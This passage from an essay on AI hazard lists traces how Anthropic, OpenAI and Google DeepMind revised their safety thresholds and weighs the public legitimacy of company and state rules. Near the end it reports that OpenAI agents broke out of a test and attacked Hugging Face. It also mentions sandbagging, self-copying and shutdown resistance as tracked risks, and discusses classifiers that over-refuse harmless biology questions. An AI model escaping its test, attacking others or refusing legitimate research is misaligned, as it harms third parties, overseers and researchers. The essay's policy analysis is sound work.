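The change with the most suspicious timing in the log concerns AI research rather than weapons. Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. It also dropped a promise to make an affirmative case that the company had dealt with the risks of any model that crossed the lower threshold.

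In this case, the old rule was plainly about to constrain Anthropic. In Anthropic's defence, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as its decision, before the threshold required it, and version 3.0 made regular Risk Reports compulsory. So the company kept much of the work but dropped the requirement to reach a particular conclusion.

Anthropic explained its later changes to the higher threshold better. In April readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling AI's capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. In July it ruled out one more case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. Its reason, which outsiders can dispute, was that such a trend may continue without accelerating. It also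 admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Persuasion, manipulation and nuclear risk

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle it through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

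Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent OpenAI models had reached "medium" on persuasion. Under the earlier framework, the company had said it would not release a model above that level, according to Fortune (2025). A rating one level higher could therefore have blocked a release. This doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped persuasion for that reason, and a company could stay one level below its limit for years. But OpenAI should have published a stronger argument than usual for the change. Its argument was weaker than usual because it never said which of its five criteria persuasion failed.

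Critics of OpenAI's update disagreed about its decision to drop persuasion from the list. thezvi rejected the argument for it entirely, while *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* defends the decision. The latter treats models that manipulate or deceive as a greater concern than models that change people's views. The same update also widened OpenAI's list in places, adding research categories for models that deliberately underperform in tests, undermine safeguards or copy themselves without permission.

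Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. The category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). AI News reports that the category builds on research into how generative AI manipulates people. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for it, including studies with human participants.

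Google's studies make it harder to argue that nobody can measure the danger, but a company can easily add a category if it alone decides when a model belongs in it. A review of the next version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to its research categories, citing the secrecy around nuclear expertise. That secrecy is real, but it was just as real in December 2023, when OpenAI put those risks on its list. The company had changed its criteria rather than learned something new about nuclear weapons. Anthropic was dealing with the same secrecy at the time by working with government specialists, yet ten months after OpenAI's change, it also took nuclear weapons out of its policy.

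On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August, the company said it was rewriting its safety framework again because its models were approaching or reaching such thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, which no earlier model had.

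OpenAI started to rewrite the rule just as it began to constrain the company. Until then, OpenAI had mostly become stricter in practice, pausing one kind of training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. If the new text keeps the Critical threshold and specifies the safeguards that the old one left open, the rewrite will look as though OpenAI has learned from experience. Raising the threshold so that Astra no longer reached it would require very good evidence.

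### Clauses about rivals

A developer can also relax its safeguards because of what other developers do, without changing its list of hazards. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe. Under the much broader October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then also invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

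OpenAI's clause of April 2025 is similar but adds a promise to stay more protective than the rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports such a clause because it makes it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, but expresses doubt that OpenAI will keep the promise.

GovAI calls Anthropic's version an "escape clause" and points out that it made all the company's commitments conditional in principle. Few readers seem to have taken it that way, because the clause was in a footnote and the policy's opening sentence was firm. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

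Version 3.0 removed that sentence and stated the condition openly. One column of the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, which includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Another lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, such as securing models against theft by most states' hackers. The company says it can't commit to these industry-wide measures on its own. It now starts from looser safeguards and will tighten them in certain cases, whereas before it started from strict ones and could loosen them if rivals were careless.

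Anthropic describes those cases in an appendix. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay development.

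Suppose three companies have highly capable models, and one of them is careless. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, so the first commitment doesn't apply. The second doesn't either, because it applies only if all rivals are careful. Anthropic would then have only its own plans and the weaker duty to catch up, even though this is when the public would most want a firm promise. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

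GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", mainly because of the lost commitment to pause. It thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. After a closer look, GovAI became more favourable. It had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. It also noted that no existing safeguard had become weaker. But it thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, for example to get the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level.

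GovAI also repeats the argument that a company has an incentive to find that its model hasn't crossed a threshold when crossing it would trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause. The written rule may then stay strict while staff interpret the evidence more and more generously. If that is the likely alternative, openly revising the rule is better, because outsiders can at least see the change.

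Anthropic explained its reasons for version 3.0 at length, and some of them drew on its experience since 2023. It had hoped then that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time models became more dangerous, but in its view they were not. It also stressed that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", which is better than waiving a rule on the day it applies. But a company that sees a burdensome rule coming can always change it early, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether Anthropic changed the policy because of what it had learned. The case for the change depends on whether Anthropic is right that stopping alone would make the world less safe, and it also has a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion.

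### How encryption came off the munitions list

In the early 1990s the US government treated most strong encryption software as a munition, so a company needed State Department approval to sell it abroad. In 1992 officials agreed to quickly approve some programs with 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to guess.

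Pressure to relax the controls grew. American companies complained that they had to sell deliberately weakened products abroad while their foreign competitors sold strong ones. Banks and early internet shops needed strong encryption to protect payments. In 1996 a National Research Council committee that included former national security officials recommended relaxing the controls step by step. Bernstein and others were challenging the controls in court.

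In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Exporters still needed licences for strong products, but companies could export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let officials recover the keys. Clinton's order also stated that exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, rejecting the industry's best argument.

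In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in under three days, using a machine that had cost less than $250,000. This showed that anyone limited to such keys was unsafe. Later that year the U.S. government dropped the key-recovery condition for exporting 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let people post open source code online if they notified the government.

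General freedom to export came about eight years after the first concession and a little over three years after the transfer between lists. Some controls remain, including the review of certain products.

The old rule had been binding all along, and companies wanted to change it because it cost them money. That motive alone would make the change look like erosion, but the reasons for it were public, and the evidence came from an expert committee, foreign competitors' products and a machine that anyone could read about. The companies also couldn't amend the rule themselves. They had to convince officials, some of whom wanted to keep it, which made it much harder to change the rule for a bad reason.

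### Do state lists only grow and company lists only weaken?

Governments sometimes remove items from their hazard lists or narrow the restrictions, as they did with encryption. China shortened its export catalogue in 2023, the Trump administration set aside the control on model weights, and the members of Wassenaar added exemptions for security researchers. These cases contradict the first half of the common claim that governments never take anything off their lists, while companies abandon their restrictions as soon as these become expensive.

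Lists still often grow. US life-science policy went from covering 15 named agents to covering almost any harmful microorganism or toxin, and China's latest draft would add more entries than its 2023 revision removed. Governments also tend to shrink a list slowly when the people it restricts have to argue for the change. Software companies had the money to argue for eight years, but a hobbyist or a foreign student would have had to give up much sooner.

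The second half of the claim is wrong about which hazards companies recognise. Of the eleven revisions in the table (twelve if Anthropic's two April updates are counted separately), five mainly added a danger or a threshold, and only two removed whole categories. The count is crude, because removing persuasion matters more than adding a lower level for a danger already on the list. But Google's framework has mostly grown, and even OpenAI's 2025 revision added several subjects for research.

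The claim is more accurate about what companies promise to do themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and OpenAI had made outside testing optional in 2025. Restrictions on users have changed differently. Four months after dropping that commitment, Anthropic released Fable 5 with its very broad biology classifier. A pause would have put Anthropic behind its competitors, whereas much of the burden of the classifier fell on biologists.

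## Whether AI hazard lists need public legitimacy

Anthropic developed its classifier with little say from biologists and no say from the people a biological attack might kill. Developers partly concede this problem. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law for the most capable models and wrote that democratic governments, not companies alone, "must ultimately determine the rules". Khan (2026) annotates the proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and replies that lawmakers would fall short of this principle if they merely ratified what companies suggest.

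The case for public legitimacy goes further than OpenAI's concession, because it covers the lists that companies already enforce. It has four premises:

1. AI developers' hazard lists limit what very many people can learn and do.
2. Whoever holds power with that reach must justify it to the people subject to it.
3. Owning the model, knowing more than others and having users' consent don't supply that justification.
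4. A public process could supply it without defeating the purpose of the lists.

If these claims are all true, a developer should put its hazard list through some kind of public process. This conclusion also depends on nothing less being enough, which some people who propose compromises deny.

### What would count as a justification

Philosophers disagree about what makes a rule-maker legitimate. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that someone normally has authority over you if following their instructions would help you act on the reasons you already have better than relying on your own judgement would. A hiker who wants to avoid avalanches does well to obey the warden who closes a slope, even though nobody elected the warden. On this view, a developer that is better than its users at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones could have legitimate authority over them,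 however it wrote its list.

Raz's test can give different results for different people. The warden has much less authority over a visiting avalanche scientist who knows the slope better, and a biology classifier might have authority over an undergraduate but not over an experienced virologist. The virologist may still have reason to accept a rule that applies to everyone, since the company can't easily tell virologists from impostors. The test also fits a classifier imperfectly, because Raz was writing about instructions that people can choose to disobey, whereas a classifier withholds the answer.

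In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane considered bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which affect billions of people but are not overseen by an elected world government. They argued that, to be legitimate, such a body must respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and keep to its own stated goals and procedures. Because outsiders usually can't tell whether it does these things, it must also give them enough information to judge and let them dispute the terms on which it is held accountable. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is an outside check of this kind.

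The closest match to an AI developer is in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), where Norman Daniels and James Sabin asked what entitles a private American health insurer to refuse to pay for a treatment. The insurer is also a company that turns down requests it could grant, for reasons that concern other people as well as the person asking. Daniels and Sabin doubted that reasonable people would ever agree on one principle for rationing care, so they set conditions on the procedure instead:

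- publicity: people can find out what the insurer decided and why
- relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the question
- appeal: patients can dispute a refusal, and the insurer revises its rules when new evidence or arguments come up
- enforcement: someone makes sure that the insurer meets the other conditions.

Anthropic's biology classifier does well on relevance, since almost anyone would accept preventing a pandemic as a good reason for a rule. It does badly on the rest, because Anthropic has explained why it restricts biology but hasn't published the classifier's constitution and doesn't give blocked users a reasoned reply. No outside body requires the company to do either.

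None of these standards requires the public to write a hazard list or vote on it, so a company can't dismiss the demand for legitimacy by arguing that a referendum on virology is impossible.

### Users who can leave and publishers who won't print

The obvious objection to the first premise is that blocked users can go elsewhere, like the Nigerian researcher who got help with a Lassa vaccine from DeepSeek. It seems odd to call a company's rule a form of power if users can avoid it by switching to another chatbot.

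Not everyone can switch, however. A hospital or university may license only one company's models and forbid staff to put its data into other models. Patients waiting for a treatment can't choose which model its developers use.

The objection also counts against the lists it is supposed to defend. If honest users can easily get a blocked answer from a free model, so can an attacker, and the block achieves little. If the leading models are so much better that an attacker would gain a lot from them, honest researchers also lose a lot when a company refuses to help. The one way out is to block answers that are dangerous only when they come from the best models, and to send the user to a weaker model that is good enough for harmless purposes. Anthropic's fallback system is designed to do this. It works for an undergraduate with a coursework question but much less well for a drug developer who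 needs the strongest model available. The first premise is therefore most convincing for professional research, and it will become more convincing if laws and industry codes push all large developers towards the same list.

Someone could accept that the lists have a wide reach and still deny that companies owe anyone a justification. A publisher may decline to print a chemistry manual because the editor finds it dull, and readers have no right to an explanation. American law protects such choices as part of the publisher's freedom of speech.

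Researchers build their daily work around a model, which makes the company that runs it more like an insurer or a telephone company than a publisher. More importantly, unlike an editor who rejects a piece on personal taste, a developer that blocks toxicology says that the answer could endanger the public, and the public has an interest in whether that is correct.

This reply supports a weaker version of the second premise: a company owes more justification the more people depend on it and the harder it is to replace. A start-up with few customers and many competitors would owe very little. "The people subject to it" must also include those whom an attack would harm, because a lax list affects them as much as a strict one affects biologists. Potential victims might want a developer to block more than it does now, so the argument for legitimacy doesn't imply that lists should be permissive.

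### Ownership, consent and expertise

Anthropic owns Fable, so it has the right to switch it off. That right doesn't mean Anthropic has judged the danger correctly, or fairly weighed the interests of the researchers it blocks against those of the people it protects.

Consent is little better as a source of legitimacy. Users accept terms of service, but few read them, and the terms don't include the classifier's detailed rules. Bystanders haven't accepted any terms. Daniels and Sabin encountered the same appeal to consent from insurers, who could point out that patients had chosen their plan, although many Americans had taken whatever their employer offered.

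Expertise gives developers a much better claim to write these lists. They know what their models can do before anyone else does, and they can correct a list much faster than the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that an ordinary regulator could keep up. He notes that companies update their models almost weekly, and that thresholds based on a model's initial training missed a generation of reasoning models, which get much of their ability from later training.

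But a hazard list contains a trade-off as well as a set of facts. Suppose that experts give each additional dangerous answer a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is then one life:

0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1

In the earlier example of a classifier with a safety margin, preventing one such answer meant blocking about 21,000 harmless questions. If answering more than one in 21,000 of those questions would have saved a life, for instance by speeding up work on a vaccine, the blocks would cause more deaths on average than they prevented. All these numbers are invented. Experts can improve each estimate, but they have no special knowledge of whether a society should accept many small, certain losses to avoid a tiny chance of an enormous one, and it isn't obvious that a virologist's opinion on this should count for more than a patient's.

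The company that employs the experts loses customers if the list is too strict and takes the blame if it is too lax. That doesn't necessarily make the experts wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to check their work. The need for speed also doesn't excuse a company from explaining a rule once it has had time to do so. Expertise can justify leaving the technical part of a hazard list to the company, at least for a while, but it can't settle the trade-off, so the third premise still holds in a narrower form.

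### What three state laws define and what they leave open

Elected legislatures might supply the public legitimacy that companies lack. California's SB 53 is already in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's SB 315 begin a year later. All three laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state with such a law and the first to require yearly independent audits.

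The table follows the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Question | Who answers it | Content of the laws |
|---|---|---|
| How large is a catastrophe? | Legislature | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
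| What must the model do? | Legislature | Give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control |
| Which developers have the main duties? | Legislature | Those that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million |
| How capable must a model be to count as dangerous? | Company | It must describe its thresholds, but the laws set no minimum |
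| Which safeguards follow? | Company | It must describe them |
| Which requests should the model refuse? | Company | It must publish general restrictions on use |
| Has the company obeyed its framework? | The state's attorney general can sue, and in Illinois an auditor checks every year | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states |

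Legislatures thus define the category and leave the criterion to companies. Their definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes a criminal who uses a model's exploit to attack a hospital. This is one of the main kinds of misuse that developers' cyber classifiers exist to prevent, but no public definition supports the companies' lists on this subject.

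Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois act to securities law, under which companies disclose their risks and investors make up their own minds. The act doesn't let the state say which models or outputs are good or bad. American legislators have good reason for this restraint, since a statute listing forbidden answers would run into the First Amendment. But the comparison has a weak point, because bystanders can't opt out of a pandemic the way investors can refuse to buy shares in a company whose risks they dislike.

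The laws also give developers a reason to promise little, because they can be fined for breaking their frameworks but not for setting high thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate document for legal compliance, and OpenAI says its main framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The companies may have other reasons for separating the documents, such as making regulators' work easier, but the separation leaves some of their more demanding promises out of the compliance document.

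Other laws may apply to those promises. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and its title page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. If the state wins on that point, a company's voluntary rules could bind it more than it intended.

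The three laws offer almost nothing to someone whose question a classifier has blocked. A developer must provide a way for people to contact it but doesn't have to answer. None of the laws limits false positives. The New York and Illinois laws expressly give individuals no right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties.

The laws also make little provision for revising the definition of the hazard. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", after hearing from academics, industry and others. This review doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk", so it covers who is regulated but not what is dangerous. In New York and Illinois, officials can recommend changes to any part of the law. New York's financial regulator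 can also write rules, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls broad. But the examples in the statute concern reporting and publication, and don't suggest that the regulator would set thresholds itself.

These laws did come out of public argument. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to put the group's June 2025 report into practice. The California Legislature names three advocacy groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

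New York's process was less orderly. Legislators passed a bill requiring companies to publish protections against "critical harm". The governor signed it in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and agreed on changes with the legislature. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law instead requires a framework describing how the company handles thresholds for "catastrophic risk". California's wording also replaced much of the rest, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks.

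The definition that all three laws depend on had one full public debate, in California, before two other states adopted it. Voters in New York can still vote against their governor over this, a power that users don't have over an AI company's board. But few voters will have heard of the change, and legislation of this kind gives the lists only a little public approval.

### Attempts to let the public in

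Critics of the fourth premise can point to 2026, when the Commerce Department's June order took two models away from the public with no published standard and the White House kept its framework for testing models secret. A public process might also leak dangerous details, or take so long that the list is out of date before anyone approves it.

The June order is a poor example of a public process because it had none of the features that Daniels and Sabin require. It shows that officials can be as unaccountable as companies. Cases of wide consultation are a better test of the worries about leaks and delay.

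The largest is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and public bodies joined the opening meeting in September 2024, and participants commented on three drafts. Companies that build the models also had their own workshops with the drafters. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act.

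The Code lists four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The first draft also included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. Developers still define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, much as they do under the American state laws. But they must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their frameworks.

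This process seems to have changed at least one company's list. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but the document it later wrote to comply with both the Code and California's law covers all four of the Code's risks, including harmful manipulation. California's definition doesn't mention manipulation, so the Code is the most likely reason OpenAI included it. The drafters published nothing that would help an attacker, because they were debating categories and procedures, not methods.

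The Code is weaker evidence that the people affected can take part. Most participants belonged to organisations with time to read long drafts, and the companies had extra access. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the adult population, to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements through an online tool called Polis and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with its own, and trained a small model on it. That model was about as capable as one trained on the company's rules and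 showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes. In 2024 Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise, called collective alignment, and published the results in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to prompts on which reasonable people disagree, and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the rankings with what its Model Spec would favour and found that they mostly matched. Where they didn't, it made some changes to the document, postponed others and rejected a few.

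Both companies decided for themselves which results to use, and neither asked the public how cautious a biology classifier should be. The exercises show that a company can get usable answers from the public at modest cost, but they don't show that it will follow answers it dislikes.

The method might suit hazard lists better than it suited general questions about how a chatbot should behave. A panel of citizens could consider how many harmless questions a developer should block to prevent one dangerous answer, because it could work from estimates without seeing the dangerous information. Most people find it hard to reason about very small probabilities, and the organisers' wording of the question could sway the result. A few days of discussion with both biosecurity specialists and researchers whose questions had been blocked would reduce these problems, but would cost far more than an online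 survey.

Delay is the more serious problem, because a list sometimes has to change within days. A company or government could issue an emergency rule first and hold the public review afterwards, provided the rule expires unless it is renewed. The Commerce Department's temporary category for unlisted items already works roughly like this.

### China's list of 31 risks

A list needs more than a public author to be legitimate. China's list, for example, is part of a national standard on the security of generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. A state standards committee wrote the standard with the help of companies and research institutes and published a draft for comment in 2024. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it sets out the kind of testing that officials expect before a company offers a chatbot to the public.

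The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and only a small part of the list concerns hazardous knowledge. The groups cover violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, harm to other people's rights, and answers that aren't reliable enough for sensitive uses such as medicine. The list includes terrorism and violence, but also inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and damaging the country's image.

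In some ways the standard is better designed than anything in the American state laws. Companies must keep a set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample. They must also keep at least 500 questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system and history, so the limit seems partly intended to stop companies from avoiding politics. Even so, the standard shows that a public rule can set a numerical limit on excessive refusal, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI leave their users to guess how much they allow.

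The standard does much worse on the philosophers' tests. Withholding criticism of the government from people doesn't help them act on their own reasons, as Raz requires, and it violates freedom of expression, which Buchanan and Keohane would count as a basic right. The standard largely meets the publicity condition, but fair-minded people who disagree with the Communist Party have no reason to accept protecting the Party's image as grounds for withholding an answer.

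A defender could reply that the list follows laws passed by China's legislature and that many Chinese people value stability more than open political debate. Many may have that preference, but nobody can find out how many, because a campaign against the list might count as prohibited content. A rule that restricts criticism of the people who wrote it removes the usual way of discovering that it is mistaken, which is a serious defect whether officials or a company wrote it.

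The Chinese case narrows the fourth premise but doesn't refute it. A public process can justify a list only if people are free to argue against the result. By that standard, a company that published its rules, answered objections and accepted outside review could have a more legitimate list than a government that did none of this.

### Between the company and the state

Several compromises would keep the developers' speed and knowledge without leaving the whole list to them. In one, a public body writes the definitions and companies apply them. The three state laws already do this in defining how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In a stronger version, the public body would also set capability thresholds and perhaps limit the share of ordinary professional requests that a developer may block.

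Khan's commentary shows how hard this would be. OpenAI's proposal relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it, and there are no agreed methods for measuring several of the dangers it covers, even in cybersecurity and CBRN. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop the methods with the companies whose models it tests. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is open to influence from whoever knows the most, and recommends public notice and comment as a protection. A cap on refusals could face another obstacle in the United States, where a developer might argue that the government was forcing it to speak.

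OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws. Khan objects that Congress could do this immediately, while the tests and definitions would take years. In the meantime, the working state rules would be gone, with no functioning federal rules to replace them.

Ball proposes giving the job to private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Several bodies would compete, so a bad standard wouldn't bind the whole industry. Ball recognises that they could also compete by being lenient, and tries to prevent this through government oversight. For hazard lists, the protection from lawsuits would give developers less reason to block harmless questions, but victims of a user's crime may find that nobody who can pay is liable.

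Another compromise is to keep some criteria secret where necessary but have independent reviewers examine them. Illinois comes closest to this. From 2028, auditors will see the unredacted versions of everything a large developer publishes under the act, and the developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. State officials who ask for the report are entitled only to the redacted version, so the auditor may know more about a company's rules than the state does. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

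The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has followed its framework and the law's other requirements, not whether its thresholds are sensible. To give a hazard list more legitimacy, reviewers would also have to judge the list itself. They could read the classifier's constitution, examine a sample of disputed blocks and publish their findings, for example that the toxicology rule blocks more clinical questions than its purpose requires.

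The reviewers' independence would depend largely on who chose them. In Illinois the developer hires and pays its own auditor, who will presumably want the contract again the next year. Khan suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could run such assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. After the events of June 2026, a developer might not trust a reviewer who answers to the Commerce Secretary. A panel with members nominated by research associations, public-health agencies and the state would be harder for any one of them to control, but it would need security clearances, technical staff and a budget that none of the three state laws provides.
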